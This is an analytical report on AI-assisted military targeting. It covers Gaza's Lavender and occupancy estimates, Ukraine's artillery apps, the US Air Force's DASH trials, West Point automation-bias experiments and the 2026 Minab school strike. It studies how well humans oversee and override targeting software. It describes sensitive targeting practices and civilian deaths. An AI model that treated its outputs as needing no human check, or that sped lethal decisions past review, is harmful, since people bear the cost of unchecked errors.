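Airwars recorded 136 strikes in October 2023 that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as it had found in any similar period in any other war. The military used nearly 15,000 bombs and missiles a month in October and November, but under 2,500 a month between February and May 2024. Tighter rules probably contributed to the fall, but the air force was also running short of the kits that turn ordinary bombs into guided ones. One of +972's sources said the military had stopped the mass bombing of junior militants mainly to save ammunition.

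### Counting the people inside a building

A casualty limit protects people only if officers know roughly how many are in the building. Early in the war, they often used a simple model. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, estimated from phone signals what share of each sector's residents remained, and assumed that every building had emptied at the same rate:

people in the building = residents before the war × share of the sector's residents still there

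The model failed badly on 16 November 2023, when Israel bombed a house on the edge of Gaza City to destroy a tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived there before the war. If a tenth of the neighbourhood's people had remained (an invented figure), the model would have estimated that about two people were in the house. There were 52 people sheltering there, and two surviving brothers counted at least 42 dead. An estimate of two would have been below a limit of 20 or even five, so a stricter limit alone would not have saved the people who died.

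One soldier described a version of this method to The Washington Post. His unit used it on about 50 buildings in northern Gaza, and the software showed a green light if it estimated that no more than a quarter of a building's usual occupants were present. Buildings with a green light went to a commander for a decision. The soldier was stunned by how crude the formula was, because it did not count people whose phones had no power or children who had no phones.

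Starting in November, American special operations officers warned their Israeli counterparts about the model. Israeli air force analysts also urged colleagues to use drones to check for civilians, but internal assessments recorded little or no action for at least several weeks. The military rarely tried to count the dead after a strike, so the officers choosing targets could hardly tell how wrong the estimates were. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four of the military's digital tools in Gaza used faulty data and inexact approximations.

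### Wrong names, weak checks and permitted deaths

Israeli strikes killed civilians for several reasons, and better software would have removed only some of them. B. said that Lavender's most common mistake was to track the wrong man after a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. A reviewer who checked only for a male voice made a separate mistake, because that check could not show that another man had the phone.

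In mid-November 2023 the air force tried to kill a man who changed money for Islamic Jihad, a militant group allied with Hamas. Officers had last checked his location seven hours before the strike. He had since left, and the strike killed two women. The officers may have identified the right man, but they relied on old information about his location.

Israel correctly identified Shaldan al-Najjar as a senior Islamic Jihad commander. When it bombed his home in 2014, it first telephoned the neighbours and fired a small projectile at the roof as warnings, and everyone escaped, including him. On 10 October 2023, under the new rules that let officers risk 20 civilians, it attacked without warning while he was visiting his siblings. The bomb killed him and 20 of his relatives, according to his brother.

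Investigators cannot always trace a mistake to its source. After an air strike in Lebanon hit the Hijazi family's car, an Israeli intelligence officer told the Associated Press that the error could have happened at any point. Old information might have pointed to the wrong house, or the crew might have hit the wrong vehicle.

Another invented example shows how much the rules can matter. Israel bombs 100 homes, each with a target and four of his relatives inside, and everyone dies. Ninety of the targets are militants, and ten are civilians whom the software wrongly marked as militants. Of the 410 civilians killed, 360 are relatives of militants, and 50 are the wrongly marked men and their relatives.

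| Change | Civilians spared | Militants who survive |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers catch half the software's mistakes | 25 | 0 |
| The software makes no mistakes | 50 | 0 |
| Commanders allow no more than three civilian deaths per strike | 410 | 90 |

The strict limit saves far more civilians than perfect software, but it also spares every militant while he is at home. Whether that is justified depends on how dangerous the militants are. B. said that many of the men on the lists posed little danger to soldiers.

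The Israeli military told The Washington Post that its tools had reduced civilian harm and made human decisions more accurate. That could be true of a single strike, since an analyst who sees more of the relevant intelligence should make fewer mistakes. But the software also made many more strikes possible, as with Maven. Mimran, who thinks Western armies must adopt AI, told the newspaper that AI had transformed the pace of targeting but not its quality. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that Israel used the tools more for speed than for accuracy.

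### Ukraine's artillery apps and battlefield maps

Ukraine's best-known systems, by contrast, are mainly used to send the position of a Russian gun or vehicle quickly to someone who can fire at it. Nadibaidze and colleagues reviewed what was public about them by September 2024. A volunteer group built Kropyva, one of the oldest systems, in 2014. A scout enters a target's coordinates on a tablet, and the app sends them to the nearest artillery battery and calculates how to aim. Between 90 and 95 per cent of Ukrainian gunners reportedly use it.

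GIS Arta shares enemy positions with artillery units, and journalists have compared it to Uber. Delta gives commanders a live map that helps them decide where and how to attack. Software from Palantir, the company behind Maven's map, combines satellite images, heat readings and drone video. Palantir's chief executive, Alexander Karp, said in 2023 that the software was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine, but he had a commercial interest in the claim, and no public count supports it.

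Some experts describe GIS Arta and similar programs as traditional software, without the learning algorithms that people usually mean by AI. These programs can still make recommendations that a person may change. If Kropyva sends a mission to the nearest battery and an officer reassigns it to one with a clearer line of fire, the officer has overridden the app. But a scout chose the target, so the override does not correct a machine's identification.

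The clearest published figure on speed is for Griselda, an AI system that collects reports from drones, satellites, social media and hacked Russian databases. Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, wrote in October 2023 that information reached its user 28 seconds after entering the system. This excludes the minutes an officer spends checking the report and deciding whether to fire. If messages used to take five minutes to arrive and the officer still needs ten minutes to review them, Griselda would cut the total from 15 minutes to about ten and a half, giving fewer targets time to escape.

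Fedorov has said that such systems combine data on Russian troops, which then informs military decisions. Nadibaidze and colleagues could not establish how often troops used Delta or with what results, and neither they nor Fedorov give a rate at which Ukrainian soldiers reject what the software proposes. A count of refused missions would not give that rate, because a battery that ignores a Kropyva mission may doubt the coordinates, but it may also be out of shells or hiding from a Russian drone.

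## Trials with officers and cadets in 2025

In a trial, researchers can score software and people on the same kind of problem, which nobody outside the armed forces could do in Gaza or Ukraine. The U.S. Air Force ran three such trials with serving personnel in 2025. The software was far faster than the people, and in the last trial the best program's plans were much more likely to be workable. But the published results do not include how often people changed the software's plans or whether their changes improved them. An experiment with West Point cadets recorded their answers before and after advice, though on the simpler task of telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones.

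### How the Air Force tested its battle managers

The Air Force calls its trials DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. The participants were mostly air battle managers, who follow a battle on screens and direct aircraft and weapons. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, the Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions. Each 2025 trial covered one of them.

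DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* reports that battle managers first worked through a simulated battle with their usual tools while programmers watched. The programmers then had about two weeks to write software to help, and tried it in similar battles with the battle managers beside them.

| Trial | Task | Programming teams | Reported speed | Reported quality |
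|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide which actions against an object are possible, allowed and useful | 4 companies, 1 military team | Crews with software decided seven times as fast | Software's error rate similar to people's |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose the best weapon for a target | 6 companies, 1 military team | Software recommended weapons in under 10 seconds | Software's accuracy similar to people's |
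| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plan a full course of action | 6 companies, 1 military team | Software up to 90% faster | Best program 97% viable, people 48% |

Crews worked without the software first, so they had more practice by the time they used it. In DASH 1 the later scenarios were similar but not identical, so crews could not repeat their earlier answers, but their difficulty may have differed from that of the earlier ones. The Air Force could have separated the effect of the software from that of practice by having half the crews start with the software. Practice is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gain in speed, but it could easily explain a small gain in accuracy.

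### The same error rate at a higher volume

In DASH 1, the software responded to more than twice as many problems as people working alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, according to Henley (2025) in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the Air Force team behind the trial, said the software's errors were on par with human error, which he called "not bad" for a week of coding.

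As with Maven's targets, a higher volume at the same error rate means more mistakes. If people get five of 50 problems wrong, software that answers 110 with the same error rate gets 11 wrong. Somebody has to catch the six extra errors, or the crew has to accept them along with the 54 additional correct answers.

The number of solutions was much larger in DASH 2. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 solutions per problem, and a person reading them all in that hour would have 0.6 seconds for each. Battle managers instead chose from ranked lists, which often included the software's reasons for the ranking. The accuracy of the options near the top therefore mattered most, but the published figures do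 not report it separately.

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the team by then, said that a single change to one company's algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent. If that estimate is right, one fault caused at least two-thirds of the program's invalid recommendations. A battle manager who knew about the fault could have rejected those recommendations with high precision, but one who did not might have missed them all. Correcting the code would have been better than relying on battle managers, because they would not have had to catch the same mistake repeatedly.

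Officials also gave different figures for the software's advantage in DASH 2. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the software made recommendations 16 times as fast as people and produced 30 times as many. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team, said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software took about eight seconds and the operators 16 minutes, which would make it 120 times as fast. He said the software produced ten options and the people three. The two officers may have been describing different programs, or one may have included the time a person needs to choose from the list. Neither comparison shows how much sooner a weapon would be on its way.

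### General Claude's warning about cloud

Claude called the trial eye-opening but said that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". For example, he said, a program might match an infrared weapon to a target without accounting for cloud, which can hide the target from the weapon's sensor. He expected that for the foreseeable future a person would have to check each plan, rejecting some and adding "a little bit more" to others to make them work.

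Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron that hosted the trials, told DefenseScoop that some programs gave inaccurate answers because the Air Force had not supplied any weather data. The cloud example is therefore not a hallucination in the usual sense of a fact an AI has made up, though The War Zone's headline uses that word for such errors. A human planner would have considered the weather without being told to. As in the MIT search experiment, people could improve the plan because they had information the software lacked.

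They could do so only if they also knew how the weapon worked. The DASH 2 scenarios included Army missile defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber operations, which most Air Force battle managers rarely use. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that he automatically thought of a reconnaissance aircraft when a satellite might do the job without putting a crew in danger, and that he lacked the training to make full use of the other services' systems. The software was most useful to him when it suggested something he would never have thought of, but he was also least able to check those suggestions.

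### The best program against the average crew

In DASH 3, American, Canadian and British personnel worked on problems ranging from planning an air strike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that they took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, 48 per cent of which were "viable and tactically valid". The software took under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best program's plans met that standard.

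The comparison is between the best of several programs and people in general. The Air Force's announcement omitted the scores of the other programs and of the best human crew. A winner's score tends to exaggerate its quality, because the winner has usually been lucky as well as good. If seven equally good programs each produced viable plans 80 per cent of the time, and judges scored 20 plans from each, the top program would score about 91 per cent on average by luck alone.

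However, luck cannot explain the whole gap. If all seven programs had really been no better than the people, at 48 per cent, the top score would still have averaged about 63 per cent through luck. Unless the judges scored very few plans, the best program almost certainly did better than the people on these problems.

The conditions also put people at a disadvantage, Ohlund said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The Air Force deliberately chose unfamiliar problems, gave people an hour, and put them under pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, including tables of how likely each missile or jammer was to work. Unlike the best programs, people forgot or misremembered these details.

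The winning program's developers had reorganised every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form the program could use. The under-a-minute figure does not include that work. This would hardly matter if an army could do the work once and reuse it for months, but in a fast-moving war somebody would have to repeat it whenever the weapons, bases or orders changed.

The Air Force itself judged which plans were viable. Its announcement does not explain the criteria, give the number of plans, or disclose whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine. Judges who knew might have favoured a tidy computer-generated plan or judged it more harshly. "Viable" also means only that a plan could work, so two plans might both pass even if one would put twice as many aircrew or civilians in danger.

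Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations in DASH 3. Henley defines hallucinations as incorrect or irrelevant outputs. Some of the failed plans should count under such a broad definition, so Ohlund probably meant something narrower. The simulation still lacked proper weather data, so staff added weather by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. The 97 per cent figure therefore does not show that the programs had overcome the problem General Claude described. None of the programs was ready for operational use, and producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out.

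### Whether people improved the software's plans

First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, said some of the software's plans were "about 80% solutions" and gave crews a starting point to build from. So people edited the plans at least sometimes. The published results compare people working alone with people who had software, or with the software's output, but they do not include scores for the same plan before and after an officer changed it.

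Such a test would not be hard to add. The software would save its original plan, the officer would edit it, and judges would score both versions without knowing which was which. In a hypothetical example, a program produces 100 plans, of which 70 are viable. Officers edit 30 of the 100, repairing 20 bad plans and spoiling three good ones, which raises the number of viable plans to 87. If 97 of the original plans were viable, officers who repaired two bad plans and spoiled three good ones would lower the number to 96. Their edits could still improve the plans in ways that the judges' pass mark does not measure, such as freeing a tanker for another mission.

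Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist who worked on the trials, said in Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* that human-machine teams would outperform any person or machine working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis casts some doubt on this, because it found that combinations tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people. In DASH 3, the best program was better than the people.

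Choosing from a list might work better than correcting a single answer, because an officer who wrongly rejects the software's only recommendation may lose the target, while an officer with ten recommendations can move on to the next. If each plan has a 70 per cent chance of being valid and the plans fail independently, the chance that three in a row are all bad is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent. But plans from one program often fail together. If the program does not account for cloud, every plan that relies on an infrared weapon will be bad on a cloudy day, and reading further down the list will not help unless the officer notices why those plans are bad.

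A decision log for such a system should record whether the officer chose the top option. An officer who chooses the fourth option has overridden the software's first recommendation, even though the fourth plan also came from the software.

### Larger trials in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force combined three kinds of tool. One proposed what to do about a target, another chose the weapon, and a third added supporting aircraft and other help. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes Captain Adam Sochia, whose crew had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier. With the software, they finished five or six in that time. The crew had also practiced for a week while the developers improved the tools, so the gain cannot be attributed to the software alone.

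Errors can accumulate when tools are linked. If each of three tools is right 90 per cent of the time, and no later tool corrects an earlier error, all three are right about 73 per cent of the time. At 97 per cent each, the figure is 91 per cent, and at 70 per cent it is 34. A person who checks the first result before it reaches the second tool can stop an error early, but would slow the process. The Air Force asked airmen and Space Force personnel to look for faults in the software's reasoning, and the programmers sitting behind them made changes quickly. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said his team was still analysing the data, though early results again showed much faster decisions.

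In a later trial, the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the battle (Henley, *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*). This is a good test of human control because if headquarters suddenly forbids strikes near a town and nobody updates the software, the officer must reject a recommendation that was correct a minute earlier. The Air Force's account includes no figures on how often crews caught such cases.

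The Army is working on plans for smaller units. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a West Point project to let commanders simulate courses of action during live operations and have AI generate some of them. Early experiments showed benefits and practical limits, and Corbett presents the findings as preliminary.

### The nine-country aircraft survey

The West Point experiment grew out of an earlier survey of the general public. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. The three clues were the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail.

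Each participant judged five practice pictures with feedback, then ten more with seven or ten seconds for each. In the harder rounds, one of the three clues was completely hidden. In most rounds, an adviser gave an opinion after the participant's first answer, and the participant could then keep or change that answer. The researchers randomly described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested and trained or still in testing and training. They also chose at random whether the advice was right.

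People changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Those with the least background in AI changed their answers on an AI's advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

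The survey measures willingness to change an answer, not automation bias, since someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well. The curve shows who listened to the AI most, but identifying who was misled most would require other data.

In the later experiment, West Point cadets got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right, and comparable civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. This difference weakens Horowitz and Kahn's earlier argument that the public was a fair stand-in for military personnel because there was no reason to expect the two groups to identify aircraft differently.

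### What the West Point cadets did

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with West Point cadets in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory international relations course to take the survey for a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of the course's points. Of these, 236 completed it, in a median time of 12 minutes. The researchers compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

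The analysis of mistakes covered only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful person could check the answer against the guide.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, share of trials counted | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Did not switch when the AI was right, share of trials counted | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) |
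| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The first and last rows count the same mistake as a share of different sets of trials. The 3.9 per cent includes trials in which the AI was right, so there was no wrong advice to follow. The advice was wrong about half the time, so cadets followed it in 20 of roughly 258 trials with wrong advice, or about 8 per cent. Civilians did so in 143 of roughly 796, or 18 per cent. The researchers' regression, a statistical model that allows for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, uses only trials with wrong advice and gives 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. These figures better measure how often wrong advice misled people.

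Cadets had even more opportunities to be misled than these figures imply, because wrong advice can only turn a right answer into a wrong one, and cadets were probably right more often than civilians before seeing the advice. If both groups were as accurate in the main rounds as in practice, cadets abandoned a right answer in about 10 per cent of the cases where the AI contradicted it, and civilians did so in about 35 per cent.

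The paper also gives conflicting figures for how often participants changed their answers. In its summary tables, cadets did so 14 per cent of the time and civilians 23 per cent, but the text gives 6.5 and 11.6 per cent. Kahn and colleagues do not explain the difference. The tables may include every changed answer while the text counts only some, such as changes that agreed with the advice. In both sets of figures, cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as civilians.

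### Did the cadets reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues treat the middle row of the table as algorithm aversion and conclude that cadets rejected good advice about as often as civilians did. The trial numbers cast doubt on this. According to the paper, the test covers trials in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer. But there were 236 cadets, each with five easier rounds, and an AI gave advice in about four rounds out of nine:

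236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

That count nearly matches the 516 trials in the table, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who keeps a correct answer after the AI confirms it has not rejected the AI's advice.

The result changes after a rough correction for trials in which the AI only confirmed a correct answer. The AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' trials. If the cadets' first answers were correct 77 per cent of the time, the AI confirmed them in about 199 of these trials. The AI disagreed with the cadets in the other 59, and they kept their wrong answer in about 30 of those, or half. The same calculation for civilians gives about 382 disagreements, in which they kept their wrong answer about 304 times, or 80 per cent. Cadets may therefore have been much better than civilians at accepting good advice as well as at resisting bad advice.

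The estimate for cadets is fragile because it depends on few cases. If time pressure had lowered their accuracy to 65 per cent, they would have kept the wrong answer in about two-thirds of disagreements. The researchers could find the actual share from their own data by counting only the trials in which the person and the AI disagreed.

Cadets who kept their answers did not necessarily distrust the AI, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge. They had just learned from the practice rounds that they were good at the task, so some may have been confident in what they saw. Others may not have wanted to think about the picture again for a tiny bonus. The War Zone mentions a clearer case of distrust from earlier Pentagon tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits. One pilot turned the assistant off before it could help because he was convinced it would put him in danger. Kahn and colleagues also cite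 the Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion, but Aegis never identified the airliner as civilian.

The advice in the experiment was right about half the time on a question with two possible answers, so it was no better than a coin toss. With the same accuracy as during practice, a cadet who ignored the advice completely would have scored about 77 per cent, while one who always followed it would have scored about 50 per cent. Nobody told the participants how accurate the advice was, so they could not have known that ignoring it was the best policy.

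The same problem affects one of the paper's more hopeful findings. Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. They switched about equally often whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Kahn and colleagues take these results as a sign that cadets respond to evidence of reliability. That would be a good habit in a real unit, provided the test results were reported honestly. In the experiment, however, the cadets were responding to a label, since the "well tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other.

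### Explanations for the cadets' better results

West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and military decision-making, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that this may have protected them from automation bias, though they say they cannot prove it. Cadets knew more about AI than civilians did and were more cautious about it. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the reverse was true of civilians. But in a regression that controlled for the other differences between the groups, neither knowledge of AI nor attitudes towards it predicted who would follow wrong advice.

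Skill at the task is another possible explanation. A civilian who was guessing had little reason to prefer his first guess to the AI's. Practice scores did not predict the mistake in the regression, but five practice pictures are a crude measure, so the regression may not have fully controlled for skill.

The groups differed in other ways too. The cadets were at an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues reply that the pictures had not changed and that most people still knew little about AI. Their reply is reasonable for the aircraft task, but people who had spent two years seeing chatbots make mistakes might have become less willing to trust a computer's advice. Testing a new civilian group in the same month as the cadets would have removed this doubt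 about timing.

Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan's 2005 drone experiment also included officers, but it was far too small to be conclusive. The West Point sample is much larger, though cadets have not yet commanded soldiers. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the test with sergeants and experienced officers, and in other services.

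Studying failures to act when the software gives no alert would require a different design from that of the West Point experiment. When participants in that experiment received no advice, they moved straight on to the next picture and had no chance to look again for something they had missed.

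## AI-assisted targeting in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026 and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas) reports that US forces used AI more than in any earlier conflict. On the first day, American missiles also destroyed a primary school in the town of Minab. People familiar with the strike have since said that commanders set aside correct warnings about old data, and that staff assumed software would warn them if the data were out of date.

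### What Maven and Claude did

The main targeting software was the Maven Smart System, a map that grew out of the Pentagon's 2017 project to find objects in drone video. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said that Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. In a March demonstration, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, showed how a user moves a detected object into a queue of possible targets for military leaders to consider. He said staff had previously done this by moving detections by hand across eight or nine separate systems.

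The military had also added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude. Lyngaas's sources said such tools searched satellite, signals and other data and flagged potential targets. American officials described Claude's role more narrowly to The New York Times (2026), saying that it does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a point of interest becomes a target once it has an identification, coordinates and a reason to attack it. The public accounts do not establish how much of this information people still supplied.

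Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said that humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when. Commanders and political leaders also set limits in advance. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) cites more than a dozen current and former national security personnel who said the Trump administration had loosened these limits by lowering the level of authorisation needed for lethal force and broadening the categories of target. As in Gaza, looser limits allow more strikes without anyone having to overrule the software.

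### From 1,000 targets a day to 5,000

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and author of a book on Maven, says that adding language models increased the number of targets Maven could process in a day from around 1,000 to 5,000 (GZERO Media, *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets*, 2026).

At 5,000 targets a day, a new one arrives about every 17 seconds. The table shows how long each reviewer could spend on a target if 20 were on duty around the clock and each target needed only one reviewer. The number 20 is invented because the real staffing is unknown.

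| Targets a day | One arrives every | Time for each with 20 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (Maven's capacity with language models) | 17 seconds | Under 6 minutes |
| 1,000 (its earlier capacity, and roughly the first day's strikes) | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| 460 (average strikes a day up to 11 March) | 3 minutes | About an hour |

Keeping 20 people on duty around the clock takes 60 people working eight-hour shifts. If two reviewers had to check each target, as the Israeli military says its procedures require, each reviewer would have less than three minutes per target at the full capacity of 5,000 targets a day. If vetting took five hours per target, the longest time sources described in Gaza, reviewing 5,000 a day would require more than 1,000 reviewers on duty at once.

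American forces had hit 5,500 targets by 11 March, according to a Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), an average of about 460 a day. If Maven had run at full capacity for those 12 days, it would have processed 60,000 targets, and the military would have struck about 9 per cent of them. The other 91 per cent would include targets waiting their turn, targets too minor to justify a missile, and perhaps the same building more than once, so it would not be a rejection rate.

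Daily averages are also a poor guide to how long staff spent on targets they prepared before the war. A headquarters might spend weeks on an important bunker and seconds on an old barracks, then strike both on the same morning.

An officer who has six minutes may not use them. The officer in Manson's account who clicked "accept, accept, accept" was an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the software at first but later changed his mind. He could see little of the reasoning behind each target it flagged. Manson does not say that he served in the Iran war, so his habits are not evidence of how officers reviewed Iranian targets.

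### The strike on the Minab school

Iranian state media reported that the attack on the Shajareh Tayyebeh school killed 168 children and 14 adults. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, including 120 children, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials for a total of at least 168 deaths, including more than 100 children under 12. The accounts differ on whether 168 is the number of children killed or the total death toll, but all three put the number of children killed above 100.

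The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. In 2013 the school building was still part of the base. By 2016, satellite pictures showed a barrier between the building and the base, and a separate entrance. A play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017.

The Defense Intelligence Agency's records still marked the building as military. The agency had concentrated on Iran's missiles and given less attention to its navy, which may help explain why nobody had corrected the entry. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool. That tool had no link to the official database the military uses to build its target lists, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database.

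So a person had found the error almost seven years before the strike but had no direct way to stop the attack, and the correction never reached the people who could act on it. The same thing happened in 1999, when an American intelligence officer doubted the target that turned out to be the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

### Warnings ignored and warnings that never came

The targeting databases did contain more general alerts that some Iranian records were years out of date and needed rechecking, according to three people CNN interviewed for a July 2026 report. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) quotes one of them: "It was obviously old info". Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, and had not reached every fixed site when the war began. Senior commanders approved strikes based on out-of-date records anyway.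 Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this directly contributed to the attack on the school. American officials neither confirmed nor denied the account.

If the account is true, people rejected a computer's correct advice. The advice was to recheck a record rather than to strike or spare a building, but a log that included it would still contain an override with a disastrous result.

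An invented example shows why commanders might ignore such alerts. Suppose a list has 1,000 targets, the database marks 300 of them as out of date, and three of those 300 are no longer military. A commander who ignores every alert will be right 99 per cent of the time and will bomb three civilian sites. Dropping all 300 targets would spare those sites but also 297 valid targets, which few commanders would accept. If each recheck took an hour, 30 people could recheck all 300 in ten hours, and almost none of the valid targets would be lost because buildings do not move. People and equipment inside might leave once the bombing began, so delay could make the strikes less effective, but much less so for a naval base than for a missile launcher on a truck.

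Some Central Command staff made a different mistake, relying heavily on Maven and expecting it to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Bloomberg's reporting on the Pentagon's internal investigation, relayed in Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. This is the less visible form of automation bias, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. In earlier conflicts, staff took hours to prepare a target list and check that each target suited the aims of the operation. With Maven, they did much of this work in minutes. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

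The CNN and Bloomberg accounts could both be accurate if the alerts stayed in the databases and did not appear in Maven, or if senior commanders saw the alerts but the staff below them did not. The published reports do not show which happened.

Civilian-harm specialists might have caught the error by other means, since their job includes mapping where civilians live, work and study, but none reviewed the Minab site. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten to one, although officials later refilled a handful of posts for the Iran campaign.

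### What remains unsettled about AI's role

In March, officials told The New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Newser reports that former military officials and others familiar with the operation gave Semafor a similar account, blaming human mistakes throughout the targeting chain. By September, Bloomberg's sources were listing overreliance on AI among the causes. Relying on software to check data that it was not checking is also a human error, so these accounts conflict less than they seem to.

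*How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, in The New Indian Express, notes that none of the reporting establishes that an AI system chose the school. Maven or Claude may have proposed it, moved it up the list, or only displayed a record that someone had entered years earlier. Which of these happened affects the machine-alone baseline. Software that took its targets straight from the database would have struck the school without human involvement, while software that compared each record with recent satellite images might have dropped it.

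Palantir has since added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target. A person familiar with the functions told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies, but did not say how many were real errors. The Minab databases already produced warnings, so new ones will help only if officers have to act on them. A commander could require that any target with an unresolved warning stay off the strike list, an advance constraint much like Patriot's Weapon Safe setting.

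The military has been slow to examine the strike. Within a week, analysts had finished the first two stages of damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible. Cohen reports in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that a third stage, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency normally reviews all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. An official told Cohen that a separate investigation by an officer from outside Central Command was meant to replace it. Cohen's sources said Central Command had restricted access to that investigation's interviews, so commanders still bombing Iran could not learn from them.

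The investigator submitted findings in April. In July, President Trump said he did not think there could be a conclusive report. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials considered the work all but complete and intended to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was continuing, and by early December it had released nothing.

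A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds in September to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by indiscriminately attacking the school, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The White House dismissed the body that commissioned the mission. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that the military's investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence, including the output of any AI system that staff had used.

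### The Pentagon's position and the case for speed

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in the spring that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones. A Pentagon official added that operators and their commanders, not the software, are responsible for using AI tools lawfully. No public evidence from Iran contradicts either statement. Both are also consistent with the Minab strike, which people approved, so they do not show how well anyone had checked the target.

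General Erik Kurilla, who ran Central Command until 2025, has made the fullest argument for speed. In Afghanistan around 2010, he said, the military could strike only as fast as it could gather and analyse data to find targets. He helped build a system that let Central Command attack more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours, and said Cooper was using it against Iran. He thinks AI gives commanders an advantage by turning hundreds of thousands of pieces of data into a more coherent picture.

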